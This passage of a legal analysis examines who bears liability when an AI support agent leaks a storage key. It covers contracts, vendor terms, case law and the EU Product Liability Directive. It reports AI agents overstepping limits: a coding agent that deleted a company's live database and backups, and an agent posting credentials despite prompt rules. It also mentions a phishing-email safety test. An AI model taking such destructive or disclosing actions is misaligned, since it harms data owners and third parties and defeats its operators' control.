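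But to recover damages for a missing warning, the retailer must also show that it would have acted on one. If it had already rejected a $20,000-a-year filter as too expensive, the builder could argue that a warning would have made no difference.

The standard of care will rise as knowledge improves. Pinsent Masons notes the taskforce's view that what counts as reasonable skill and care with AI will change over time. A builder that has finished its work would not normally have to return whenever new guidance appears, but one that the retailer pays to maintain the agent might.

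### If the customer refused a safer design or changed the prompt

The popcorn fire case shows how a court might treat a customer that turned down extra protection. The owners had considered an additional detection system from ADT but did not go ahead with it. They had also ignored their own risk department's advice to install sprinklers. ADT was still liable for its careless design, but had to pay only a quarter of the damages.

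Suppose the builder proposed a filter and the retailer refused to pay for it. If the builder explained the danger in writing and did the rest of its work competently, it has a strong defence to a claim for carelessness. It could still be liable for giving the agent a key to the whole storage account when the retailer had asked only for access to order files.

A builder that promised a result cannot rely on the refusal so easily, because the wind farm builder was liable even though E.ON had specified the faulty standard. If the retailer insists on a prompt with no filter, the builder should withdraw its promise that the agent won't disclose the credential, or get the retailer to accept the risk in the contract.

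If the retailer changes the agent after launch, the parties have to work out whether the change caused the leak. If the retailer edits the prompt to say "include the full error log in every reply" and the agent then posts the key, the edit is an obvious cause. If the retailer only changed the greeting, the builder should remain responsible. The parties will need dated copies of the prompt to tell these cases apart, and they may have to run the same request many times with both the old and new versions, because a single run is weak evidence.

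A similar problem arises when the retailer changes the model without telling the builder. In tests where an inbox held both a phishing email and a genuine task, Ahmed and colleagues found that a written policy on protecting credentials raised Gemini 3.6 Flash's rate of completing the task safely from 2.2% to 34.4%. GPT-5-mini's rate was about 27% to 28% with or without the policy. A builder that tested its prompt on one model should not be responsible for how the prompt works on a model the retailer chose later, unless the builder agreed to test the change.

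### What lawyers advise customers to ask for

Lawyers now advise customers to treat an agent more like an outsourced worker than like software. *Contracting for Agentic AI Solutions* (2026), by Mayer Brown, a law firm that often advises on outsourcing, suggests starting with a written "delegation of authority" that lists what the agent may do, what it may not do and when it must ask a person. The supplier then promises that the agent will stay within those limits.

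Mayer Brown also suggests that the builder promise that the agent's work will meet the professional standard that would apply if people had done it. A careful support worker would not paste a storage key into a public thread, so this clause would let the retailer prove a breach without showing which part of the builder's design was careless.

The advice changes when a contractor assembles an agent from other companies' products, as the retailer's builder did. Mayer Brown's *Key Contract Issues in Agentic AI Implementation and Integration Deals* (2026) recommends that the party with the power to make a decision generally bear more of the risk from it. If the builder picked the software and connected the storage tool, it should take responsibility for those choices. Builders often try to describe their choices as recommendations the customer accepted, so the retailer should watch for that wording.

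Mayer Brown concedes that responsibility is often hard to trace, since a failure may come from the customer's data, a change to the model or an outage elsewhere. It therefore suggests that a builder that blames the customer should have to report the problem promptly, limit the damage where it reasonably can, and show that the problem caused the failure.

*Agentic AI contracts*, by the Australian law firm Lander & Rogers, focuses on what agents must never do. It discusses PocketOS, a software company whose founder said in April 2026 that a coding agent had deleted its live database and backups. PocketOS had to rebuild its records from a three-month-old copy. The firm recommends listing prohibited actions in the specifications and using "negative testing" to check that the agent refuses them before the customer accepts the agent. Its examples of prohibited actions include deleting data and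 altering audit logs, and the retailer could add disclosing credentials.

Lander & Rogers also wants a named person, such as the customer's head of information security, to approve any new tool or permission in writing. A supplier that can update the agent remotely should give notice first and be able to reverse an unapproved change.

Both firms want customers to have access to detailed logs. Mayer Brown lists the prompts, the tools the agent used and the model version, and says access should continue for a reasonable time after the contract ends. Customers may also want a way to stop the agent. Morgan Lewis' *Contracts for AI Agent Development and Implementation Part 2* (2025) describes "kill-switch" rights for this purpose, along with duties to pause or retrain a model that produces harmful results, even if the service is technically available.

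*Be Careful When Contracting Agentic AI to Mitigate Serious Risks*, from Today's General Counsel, warns that audit rights and compliance clauses give a false sense of security unless the customer assigns people to monitor and enforce them. A small retailer may be better off paying for a filter than for the right to inspect logs that none of its staff can understand.

### A weak clause and a stronger one

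The retailer's contract might contain this sentence:

> The builder will use reasonable efforts to configure the agent so that it does not disclose confidential information.

A stronger version would say:

Under the contract, the agent may only read order files and reply in support threads, unless the retailer's head of security agrees in writing to more. The builder promises that no working credential will reach the model or appear in the agent's posts, except one that a user has typed. Separate software will hold the storage key, which will open order files only, and a filter will remove keys from logs and posts. Before launch, and after any change to the model, prompt or tools, the builder must test the agent on 3,000 logs containing fake keys, and the agent passes only if it reveals none. The builder must record the agent's prompts, tool use and posts, keep the records for 12 months,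 and let the retailer read them at any time. It must also report a suspected disclosure within 24 hours, and the retailer may stop the agent at any time. The builder is not responsible for a disclosure to the extent that the retailer caused it by changing the agent without the builder's written agreement.

The weak clause requires the retailer to prove that the builder did not try hard enough, while under the stronger one it only has to point to the key in the public thread. The word "configure" in the weak clause also suggests that the builder's duty ends at launch, whereas the stronger clause applies for as long as the agent runs. The builder might argue that "confidential information" means business secrets and customer records, so the stronger clause names credentials.

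The limits on the agent's authority keep its job from growing unless someone decides to expand it. The promise about separate software and a filter gives the retailer something to check before a leak. It also makes a breach easier to prove if the parties later disagree about the promise of no disclosure. If the agent fails the tests, the retailer has grounds to refuse it, but passing them would not excuse a later leak.

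The records would show how the key reached the log and who last changed the prompt. The 24-hour notice matters because a stolen key keeps working until someone cancels it. The right to stop the agent prevents a second leak while the parties investigate. The last sentence protects the builder only from liability for the part of the loss that the retailer's change caused.

The retailer may not get all of this for $150,000. Lander & Rogers expects customers to have more bargaining power with small developers than with large ones, but small developers usually cannot pass such promises on to the big companies whose models they use. A builder that agreed to the stronger clause would therefore carry some risk it could not control.

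### Can anyone promise how a model will behave?

Suppliers often object that no one can warrant a probabilistic system. A model may respond differently to the same request, and the builder cannot inspect every possible reply in advance. Mayer Brown reports that some AI suppliers use this argument to refuse even to promise that their product will match its documentation.

The usual reply is that the builder can make promises about the controls around the model. Lander & Rogers compares this with cyber security, where suppliers agree to use particular protections but do not guarantee that nobody will break in. The retailer's builder could promise that the key opens only order files and that the filter removes keys in listed formats. Ordinary software does both jobs, so the model's unpredictability is no reason to refuse either promise.

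A builder can promise that its agent will not disclose a credential without being certain of it, because a warranty only settles who pays if something goes wrong. If one in 20 projects led to a $600,000 loss from a disclosure, the promise would cost the builder an average of $30,000 per project, which it could add to its price.

Nobody yet knows whether the chance of a leak is one in 20 or one in 2,000. The builder may also face many losses at once, since a single model update could affect every customer for whom it built the same kind of agent. A small builder could not survive several $600,000 claims at the same time, so it is fair for it to make firm promises about its controls and to promise only reasonable care for the rest. A retailer that accepts those terms will bear the loss if a key leaks even though the controls worked as promised, so it has good reason to issue a key that gives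 as little access as possible.

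## How much of the risk do vendors' standard terms leave with the customer?

When a supplier breaks a promise, the customer can recover only what the contract allows. If the retailer's builder and vendor each cap their liability at the fees they received, the retailer can recover at most $198,000 of its $600,000 loss, and other clauses can reduce that to nothing. The retailer may be able to negotiate with its builder, but the vendor's software comes on standard terms, which a small business can seldom change.

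### What four vendors offer

OpenAI and Anthropic sell models that businesses use to build agents. The table compares OpenAI's May 2025 Services Agreement with Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* as they stood in November 2026. According to ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms, OpenAI's January 2026 version keeps the same cap and still excludes indirect loss. The third column covers Anysphere's *Master Services Agreement* for Cursor, a coding agent that the company has renamed Grok Build. The last column covers the August 2026 terms of Docker (2026), which sells tools for running software in isolation and now offers sandboxes for agents.

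| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anysphere | Docker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs and actions | Customer answers for its use of outputs | Customer must judge whether outputs suit its use | Customer bears all risk of code that runs automatically | Customer answers for all agent actions, authorised or not |
| Cap on liability | 12 months' payments | 12 months' fees | 12 months' payments | 12 months' payments for the service concerned |
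| Exceptions to the cap | Gross negligence, wilful misconduct, indemnities | Indemnities | Gross negligence, wilful misconduct, indemnities | None listed |
| Excluded losses | Indirect loss, including lost profits, with some exceptions | Indirect loss, including lost profits and data | Indirect loss, and all lost data, revenue and profits | Indirect loss, including lost data and "failure of security mechanisms" |
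| Vendor's indemnity | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims | US patent and copyright claims |
| Customer's indemnity | Claims about its applications, content or misuse | Claims about its inputs, data or misuse | Claims about rights in its data, or misuse | Claims about anything its agents do, its data or misuse |
| Credentials the customer must look after | Account logins | Its account | Account logins | All keys and credentials used with agents |

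Docker's terms leave the most risk with the customer. Its customers are responsible for everything an agent does as if they had done it themselves, even if they never approved the action and could not have foreseen it. If a retailer told its agent never to reveal keys and the agent leaked one anyway, the retailer would be as responsible under that clause as if it had posted the key itself.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, make users responsible for what its "dots and related agentic features" do and share. That rule does not clearly cover an agent that a contractor builds on OpenAI's models, but the general agreement already makes customers responsible for how they use outputs.

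Vercel, which hosts websites and apps, announced in *Updates to Legal Terms* (2026) that it was clarifying "shared responsibility" for actions that AI takes on a customer's account. But the clause, as ConductAtlas quotes it, makes Vercel "not responsible for any loss" from the actions of connected tools or its own AI features, which seems to leave Vercel with no share of the responsibility for those losses.

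Some vendors accept more of the risk. According to PromptArmor's *Vendors are Deflecting Liability for Anything 'AI'*, the data company Splunk appears to remain liable for defects in its AI features and for its own gross negligence, while customers are liable for misconfiguration and missing human review. PromptArmor sells alerts about changes in vendors' terms, so it has a reason to make the trend sound alarming, but the terms in the table support its main point.

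Only Docker's rule on credentials plainly covers something like the retailer's storage key. The other three mainly cover access to the customer's account with the vendor, which matters when an agent leaks the key to the model service. Anthropic makes customers responsible for all activity under their accounts and for the resulting fees, so a business whose key is stolen could owe Anthropic for the thief's usage.

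### How the clauses work together

The four main clauses each do a different job. A disclaimer shrinks what the vendor promises, so there may be no broken promise to sue over. If there is one, an exclusion removes certain kinds of loss from the claim, and the cap limits the total for whatever remains. The customer's indemnity runs in the opposite direction, since it makes the customer pay when an outsider sues the vendor. If the vendor has broken a promise, the customer ends up with:

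recovery = the smaller of (the cap) and (its losses − excluded losses) − what it owes under the indemnity

If the disclaimer means that the vendor broke no promise, the customer recovers nothing but still owes the indemnity.

The disclaimers leave some room for a claim. OpenAI and Anysphere promise that their services will substantially match their documentation. If either company's documentation said that a filter removed keys from logs, and a bug let one through, a customer could show a breach. Anthropic and Docker supply their services "as is" and do not make the same promise in these terms.

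The Register reported that Claude gave wrong advice about .claudeignore files. That advice was a model output, and Anthropic's business customers acknowledge in their contract that factual statements in outputs may be false and need independent checking. Anthropic can therefore use this disclaimer to argue that customers who followed the advice should have checked it first.

The effect of excluding indirect loss is harder to predict because courts disagree about what "indirect" means. English courts have traditionally limited it to unusual losses that arise from special circumstances, which would let the retailer claim the ordinary costs of a leak. US courts often read the word "consequential" more widely. In *Silverpop Systems v. Leading Market Technologies* (2016), hackers broke into an email marketing service that stored a customer's list of addresses. A federal appeals court held that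 the list's lost value was a consequential loss, so the contract barred the claim.

Of the retailer's three losses, the $90,000 in cloud charges probably has the best chance of counting as direct, because the stranger used the leaked key to run up those charges. The vendor would argue that the $210,000 for investigation and notices, and especially the $300,000 in customers' claims, resulted less directly from the leak. If the contract excludes "lost data", the retailer could respond that the stranger only copied its records and it still has them.

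### What the retailer could recover

The retailer pays its vendor $48,000 a year and paid its builder $150,000. If each company caps its liability at that amount, and the retailer proves that both broke their contracts, it can recover $198,000 and must bear the other $402,000 of its loss. The next table adds the other clauses.

| Terms that apply | Most the retailer can recover | Loss it keeps |
|---|---:|---:|
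| Both caps, with no other limits | $198,000 | $402,000 |
| The vendor's disclaimer defeats the claim against it | $150,000 | $450,000 |
| The builder also excludes indirect loss, and only the cloud charges count as direct | $90,000 | $510,000 |
| Neither supplier broke a promise | $0 | $600,000 |

A builder's promise that no credential will be disclosed doesn't raise the cap on its liability, so a retailer that negotiates for that promise should negotiate the cap at the same time.

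The first row also assumes that the retailer has been a customer of the vendor for a full year. These caps are based on what the customer paid in the 12 months before the event, so if the retailer pays $4,000 a month and the key leaks after three months, the vendor's cap is $12,000. Anysphere's *Terms of Service*, which cover customers without the master agreement, set the cap at six months' payments or $100, whichever is greater, so a programmer paying $20 a month could recover at most $120.

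The indemnity could leave the retailer worse off than if it had no claim. Suppose the 40,000 customers sued the vendor instead of the retailer, won their $300,000, and cost the vendor $100,000 in lawyers' fees. Under an indemnity like Docker's, the vendor could ask the retailer for all $400,000. Even if the vendor owed the retailer the full $48,000, the retailer would still owe the vendor $352,000 on top of its own $300,000 loss.

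The retailer would have arguments against paying. The indemnity in Anthropic's terms does not apply to the extent that the claim arises from Anthropic's own breach or violation of law. Docker's has no similar exception for claims about agents, but courts often require clear wording before they make one company pay for another's carelessness. OpenAI's covers claims related to the customer's own applications, which would probably include a support agent built on OpenAI's models.

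A customer can also lose the cap on its own liability by mistake. OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Anysphere's terms cap both sides' liability, but Anysphere's remove the customer's cap if the customer breaks the rules on use. One of those rules forbids sending Anysphere data covered by the payment card industry's security standard. A shop that lets Anysphere's coding agent read a file of card numbers could therefore face unlimited liability, and may not realize it until after a leak.

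### The customer that did everything right

Vendors' standard terms can leave even a careful customer with most of the loss. *Agentic AI* (2026), a February briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance, warns that even when a customer has configured an agent correctly, "liability may still fall entirely on them." It explains that vendors' indemnities usually cover intellectual property, while agents are more likely to harm third parties in other ways, such as by misusing personal data. Vendors also usually exclude liability for the losses that a faulty agent is most likely to cause.

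Suppose the retailer had issued a key that opened only the order files and had switched on the vendor's filter, but a bug in the filter let the key through. The narrow key would have prevented the $90,000 in cloud charges, leaving a total loss of $510,000. A vendor that had promised its product would match its documentation would owe at most $48,000. A builder that had promised only to work carefully, and had done so, would owe nothing. The retailer would bear $462,000, $60,000 more than if both suppliers had been at fault and paid up to their caps.

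Under Docker's terms, the same retailer might recover nothing, because Docker excludes losses from the failure of security mechanisms. The retailer's best argument would be that this exclusion appears in a list of indirect losses and so should not cover direct ones. Anysphere's terms rule out that argument for lost data, revenue and profits by excluding them "whether direct or indirect."

### Why vendors insist on these terms

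Vendors have a reasonable case for leaving this risk with the customer. The retailer's loss is more than 12 times its annual fee, and the vendor had no say in how much damage the key could do. Another customer might pay the same $48,000 and connect its agent to a payment system, where one leak could cost $50 million. The vendor usually cannot see which data an agent can reach, so it cannot price the risk. Docker's contract divides responsibility the same way, leaving customers to choose which files and network addresses an agent can use.

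Full cover would also raise the price for everyone. If one customer in 100 suffered a $600,000 leak each year, it would cost the vendor an average of $6,000 per customer, or an eighth of the retailer's fee. At one in ten, it would cost $60,000, more than the fee. Nobody has good figures for the rate, and a single bad update could cause many leaks at once.

Buyers reply that permissions are only part of the issue. Clifford Chance points out that the supplier largely controls whether the agent stays within the permissions the customer has set, yet the customer pays when it doesn't. The vendor is also the only party that can repair its filter, and it can spread the cost of failures across all its customers. If PromptArmor has read Splunk's terms correctly, at least one large vendor is willing to accept liability for defects in its product.

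The vendors' argument is convincing when a customer gives an agent a key with access to everything, but weak when an enforced control fails, because the customer has followed the vendor's advice and cannot inspect the code. A clause like Docker's treats both cases alike. A fairer contract would keep the ordinary cap for the first case and set a higher one (a "super-cap") for failures of the vendor's own controls. If the higher cap were five years' fees, the retailer could recover up to $240,000 from the vendor for the broken filter, but would still bear more than half of the loss.

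Clifford Chance thinks customers that pay a lot may win terms like these, and expects standard terms to improve as they did for earlier cloud software. It accepts that buyers of off-the-shelf tools may not have that option for now. They will have to protect themselves by limiting what the agent can do.

### Unfair terms in Britain and the EU

The Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 lets English courts refuse to enforce an unreasonable limit on liability, even between businesses, if the limit covers negligence or appears in one side's standard terms. The supplier has to prove that the limit was reasonable when the parties made the contract. If the limit is a cap, the court also considers the supplier's resources and whether the supplier could have insured itself.

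In *St Albans City and District Council v International Computers* (1996), the courts refused to enforce a supplier's £100,000 cap on liability. The supplier's faulty software had overstated how many people would pay a local tax, and the council claimed more than £1 million. The supplier was insured for £50 million, and the few other companies that could have done the work used similar terms.

The Court of Appeal reached the opposite result in *Watford Electronics v Sanderson* (2001). It enforced a cap of about £105,000 against a claim for £5.5 million because two experienced businesses with roughly equal bargaining power had negotiated the contract. A small retailer would argue that it resembles the council, since the four vendors' caps are nearly identical and it had no chance to bargain. The vendor would argue that a $48,000 subscription did not include insurance against a $600,000 loss,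 and that the retailer could have bought its own.

The Act may not apply to American vendors at all. Docker's terms apply English law to UK customers, but the Act's main controls do not apply when English law governs only because the parties chose it. Without that choice, a US law would probably govern. Anthropic's terms apply Irish law to UK customers. The Act is therefore likely to be more useful against a British builder.

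It also offers little protection against an indemnity. In *Thompson v T Lohan (Plant Hire)* (1987), the driver of a hired excavator negligently killed a man. The Court of Appeal let the excavator's owner pass his widow's claim on to the business that had hired the machine, because the indemnity did not reduce what she received. The retailer's promise to cover outsiders' claims against the vendor works in much the same way.

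The EU's main directive on unfair terms protects only consumers. Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has protected businesses from some terms that another business imposes on them. Its rules apply to terms about access to data or liability for breaking data-related duties, and they treat an exclusion of liability for gross negligence as unfair. A court might decide that these rules don't cover a key leaked by a support agent. German courts review standard terms between businesses more generally, so a customer whose contract falls under German law has a better chance of successfully challenging the vendor's terms.

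### Gross negligence and wilful misconduct

OpenAI and Anysphere do not apply their liability caps to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. OpenAI also allows claims for indirect loss in those cases, but Anysphere does not. Anthropic and Docker list neither exception, but both apply California law to their US customers, which limits how far they can restrict their liability.

In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), California's Supreme Court held that a contract cannot limit damages for wilful injury. It added that companies may still limit damages for a breach of contract that violates no separate legal duty. California courts also generally refuse to enforce a release from liability for future gross negligence. New York's highest court applied a similar rule to limits on liability in *Sommer v. Federal Signal* (1992), after a fire alarm monitoring company failed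 to pass on signals from a burning skyscraper.

Gross negligence is an extreme departure from ordinary care, so a bug in a filter would rarely qualify. The retailer would have a much stronger case if the vendor's engineers had known for months that the filter let keys through and the company had kept selling it without a warning. Delta Air Lines has claimed gross negligence against the security company CrowdStrike over a faulty update. Courts will probably publish few rulings about AI vendors, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Docker send most of their US business disputes to private arbitration.

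### Duties and people the contract cannot reach

A vendor cannot use its contract with the retailer to escape duties that a statute imposes for other people's benefit. If the vendor processes the customers' records and breaches its own duties under the GDPR, those customers can claim compensation from it regardless of what the retailer agreed to. It is less clear whether the contract's liability cap still applies when the retailer has paid the customers and seeks to recover the vendor's share of the compensation.

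Some US courts have also refused to let a business use an indemnity to escape a statutory duty. In *Managing AI Deployment Risks* (2026), published by PLUS, an association for the professional liability insurance industry, two lawyers describe a developer sued over housing that disabled people could not properly use. A federal appeals court would not let the developer pass all of the liability to its architect, reasoning that this would weaken the developer's incentive to comply. Other courts have let a defendant recover a proportionate share of its liability.

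These cases concern discrimination. If courts extended the reasoning to data security, the vendor could not pass all of its statutory liability to the retailer, and the retailer could not pass all of its own to the builder.

A cap also does not bind people who never agreed to it. If the retailer's 40,000 customers have a valid claim against the vendor, they can seek their full $300,000 despite the $48,000 limit. According to lawandkoffee's *The Contract You Signed Before Your AI Agent Existed*, EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt new product liability rules that may let injured people claim directly against a software maker regardless of such contracts.

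The retailer cannot protect itself by copying the vendor's clauses into its own terms for shoppers. British and EU consumer law would let shoppers challenge a liability cap as unfair, and a contract cannot take away their right to compensation under the GDPR. California voids any term that waives consumers' rights under its privacy act, including the right to sue over stolen data.

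## When can outsiders hold the maker of the model or agent software liable?

The vendor's liability cap does not bind the retailer's 40,000 customers, but they still need a legal basis for suing the vendor or the model developer. Product liability requires no contract and often no proof of carelessness, but it mainly compensates people for injuries and damaged property, and these customers have suffered neither. They would probably lose such a claim in both the US and the EU, even if they proved the software was defective. Their chances would improve if the stranger had used the key to hurt someone, damage property or, in the EU, delete private files.

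### Three kinds of defect

A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its own design, like a bottle that leaves the factory with a crack. Software seldom fits this description because every copy is the same. The most likely candidate is a vendor's filter that is meant to remove keys but lets one through because of a coding error. Even then, a court might call the error a design defect, since every customer received it.

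A design defect is a danger that exists even when the product is made as intended. The Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability (1998), which many US courts follow, generally requires the claimant to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. California's test is easier for claimants to meet. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), they can show that the product was less safe than ordinary consumers expect. Or they can show that the design caused their injury, and the maker must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

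A maker can also be liable for failing to warn of a foreseeable danger. The retailer's customers could not have acted on a warning because they did not control the key, so they would have to argue that the vendor should have warned the retailer. Many vendors already publish warnings that prompts do not protect secrets, so a design claim is more promising.

### Is the software a product?

Strict liability applies to products, and US courts have not settled whether software is one. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) contrasts two 2023 rulings on social media. A California state court dismissed a design claim against Meta because Facebook was "more akin to a service than a product." A federal court in the same state considered whether each disputed feature was a product, rather than classifying whole platforms.

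Courts also distinguish a product from the ideas it conveys. Rinkerman (2026), *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers*, a lawyer's slides on recent cases, includes two examples. In 2002, a court ruled that the video game *Mortal Kombat* did not count as a product in a claim that it had inspired a stabbing. In 2022, a Florida court treated Lyft's app as a product because the claimant, whom a Lyft driver had hit, blamed the way the app worked.

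A claim over a leaked key resembles the Lyft claim more than the video game one. The key is text, but it harms people by giving access to a system, and nobody has to read it or be persuaded by it. The vendor could still argue that it supplies a service rather than a product, especially if its software runs only on its own servers.

### The chatbot cases

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) is the best-known US ruling on whether an AI chatbot is a product. Megan Garcia sued the maker of the Character.AI app, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. The company asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case, arguing that its app was a service and that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims continue. She treated the app as a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in it "rather than ideas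 or expressions within the app", and she declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

She also allowed a claim against Google as a component maker. A component maker can be liable if its component was defective and caused the harm, or if it was substantially involved in integrating the component and the integration made the finished product defective. Garcia alleged that Google had supplied technology and helped build it into the app. By analogy, a model developer that only sells access to a general model would be harder to sue over the retailer's leak than one whose engineers helped connect the model to the storage tool.

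The parties announced a settlement on 7 January 2026, so no court decided whether the app was defective. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the product question as still open when the claims went forward. That description is fair, because Conway was deciding only whether Garcia's allegations, if true, could support a claim.

A larger group of cases, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP 5431), is pending in San Francisco. On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* in the Superior Court of California brought together twelve lawsuits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge took over. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, dependency or suicide.

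One of the twelve cases shows how lawyers can base a design claim on a chatbot's replies. The parents of Zane Shamblin allege that ChatGPT was less safe than consumers expect and that its risks outweighed its benefits, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025). They say safer designs were feasible, including ending conversations about self-harm and connecting users in crisis with human help. In the coordinated cases, OpenAI describes ChatGPT as a "software-based service", according to National Law Review.

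In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), a litigation organisation, announced three more suits that it expects to join the group. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, counted four. No court appears to have decided yet whether ChatGPT is a product in these cases. The judge in a related federal case, over a man who killed his mother and himself, refused to pause it for the state proceedings, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

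All of these lawsuits concern injury or death, which a leaked key seldom causes. The courts hearing them could establish that AI software is a product and that its maker must use a safer design where one is feasible, but they are unlikely to decide whether someone can recover a purely financial loss.

Three suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University may be more useful to outsiders. In one, the estate of a man killed in the shooting is suing OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. Like the retailer's customers, the victim was harmed by a criminal who had obtained something from an AI system. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss all three, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. It argues that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information, and that ChatGPT is not a product.

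A ruling for OpenAI on the first argument would not necessarily protect the retailer's vendor. Facts about weapons are available elsewhere and have many lawful uses, but a working key to someone else's storage is secret, and a stranger has almost no lawful use for it.

The vendor might also rely on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from many claims over content that someone else provided. It could argue that the key came from the retailer's log. The customers would answer that they are suing over the software's design. National Law Review says plaintiffs increasingly take this approach to avoid Section 230.

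### The case for a safer design

If the stranger had found a customer's home address in the copied records and attacked her there, the customer would have an injury that product liability covers. She could argue that the vendor's software was defective because it let the model read the key.

Her lawyers would start with the software's design. It passed an error log to the model without removing secrets, although the vendor knew that models sometimes repeat what they read, even when a prompt forbids it. A safer design was available, since Kenney and colleagues had built one that keeps the key away from the model. An agent with that design could still have looked up order files, so the retailer would have lost little. The design would also have prevented the injury, because the model would never have received the key.

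Cost also favours this claim. If a vendor with 2,000 customers spent $1 million a year on a filter for all of them, it would pay $500 per customer, while the retailer would pay $20,000 for its own. A vendor that already sells the protection as an option, or ships it switched off, would find it especially hard to argue that the design is impractical.

She would have a weaker claim against the model developer, because nobody knows how to build a useful model that never repeats a secret. National Law Review suggests that design claims may fit AI poorly because no particular line of code produces a particular output, and quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on how opaque these systems are. That objection is weak for the software around the model, because engineers can identify the exact step that copied the log into the context window. She should therefore sue the company that made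 that software, which may also have trained the model.

### The vendor's defence

The vendor would answer that it sold a general tool and that the retailer and its builder made it dangerous. They issued a key to the whole storage account, let the agent post in public, and left off protections that the documentation recommended. The vendor could not see any of those choices.

*Scarangella v. Thomas Built Buses* (1999) supports this defence. A reversing school bus injured a driver in a bus company's yard. The manufacturer had offered a reversing alarm as an option, but the company had not bought it. New York's highest court held that the bus was not defective without the alarm. A manufacturer can leave a safety device optional if the buyer knows the product well and knows that the device is available, the product is reasonably safe without it in some normal uses, and the buyer can weigh the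 risks of its own use.

A professional agent builder that chose the vendor's software would probably meet that description, but a small shop that bought a finished agent would not, particularly if the relevant setting was buried in a long manual. The defence also fails if the retailer switched on the filter but a bug let the key through.

The documentation alone is a weaker defence. Under the Restatement, a warning is not a substitute for a reasonably safe design, and the customer who was attacked never saw the documentation. Still, a clear warning helps the vendor show that the builder knew the risk, which is part of the test in the bus case.

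A vendor would probably not have to pay the retailer's customers their $300,000, even if it had no good defence. In the US, the economic loss rule normally excludes purely financial loss from product liability too. It is also unclear whether copying files damages property, since the originals remain intact.

### The EU's new directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, settles whether software is a product by listing it as one in Article 4. The directive covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. Under Recital 13, part of its explanatory introduction, software counts whether it is stored on a device or runs in the cloud, and AI systems are given as an example. The directive excludes free and open-source software that its developer supplies outside any commercial activity.

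The recital also excludes "information", so the vendor might argue that the agent's post was only information. A claimant would reply that the agent was the defective product and the post was what it did wrong.

Several companies could be liable under Articles 4 and 8:

- **The vendor**, as manufacturer of the agent software.
- **The model developer**, if a defect in its model made the agent defective. It has a defence if the fault lay in how another company designed the agent.
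- **The builder**, as manufacturer of the finished agent.
- **The retailer**, possibly, because the definition of a manufacturer includes a business that has a product designed for it.
- **An importer or authorised representative**, if the manufacturer is outside the EU.

Companies that are liable for the same damage are each liable for all of it. They cannot use a contract to limit what they owe the injured person.

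A product is defective under Article 7 if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its foreseeable use, its cybersecurity requirements and any ability to keep learning. If the product's purpose is to prevent damage, they must also consider whether it failed to do so. This would help someone suing over a broken filter. Under Recital 31, a warning cannot make a defective product safe, so the vendor's documentation would help its defense no more in the EU than in the US, and perhaps less.

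The directive also makes defects easier to prove. Under Article 9, if a claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The claimant could ask for test results and earlier reports of leaks.

Article 10 requires courts to presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose that evidence, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. A court must also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

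The stranger's crime would not reduce the vendor's liability either. Under Article 13, a manufacturer remains fully liable when a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage, and recital 55 gives the example of someone exploiting a security weakness. An English court that followed the UK taskforce's comparison with a knife manufacturer might be more sympathetic to the vendor.

### Would the directive help the retailer's customers?

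The retailer's leak happened in February 2026, so the 1985 directive would apply. That directive does not mention software and covers only death, injury and damage to private property. The customers would also recover nothing under the new directive if the retailer had launched the same agent in 2027.

Only individuals can claim under Article 5, so the retailer cannot recover its own $300,000. Article 6 limits compensation to death and injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for professional purposes, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. The stranger copied the customers' records but did not destroy them. Recital 20 distinguishes destroyed data from leaked data, and under recital 24 neither pure economic loss nor an invasion of privacy is enough for a claim.

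The result changes with what the stranger does. The table assumes that a defect in the agent caused each leak.

| What the stranger did with the credential | Claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| Ran up the retailer's cloud charges | No, the retailer is a company |
| Copied customers' names and orders | No, but customers may have a GDPR claim |
| Deleted the retailer's sales records | No, the data were professional |
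| Deleted customers' family photos, with no other copy | Yes, for the customers' resulting losses |
| Switched off customers' heating, so that pipes burst | Yes, for damage to their homes |
| Harassed a customer, who developed a diagnosed anxiety disorder | Yes, if she can show that the leak caused it |

A retailer that prints family photos or sells connected heating controls therefore exposes its vendor to much more liability than a shoe retailer does, and the vendor may not know which kind it is supplying.

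The directive takes effect through national laws, which member states must adopt by 9 December 2026. If a state is late, its residents generally cannot enforce the directive itself against a private company. They must rely on existing national law, which courts must read in line with the directive as far as they can. These rules do not apply in Great Britain, where the Consumer Protection Act 1987 still follows the 1985 directive.

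### The directive that the EU abandoned

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, might have helped with financial losses. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 for claims based on fault, such as negligence. It would have applied to any kind of damage that national law already compensates, and both people and companies could have used it.

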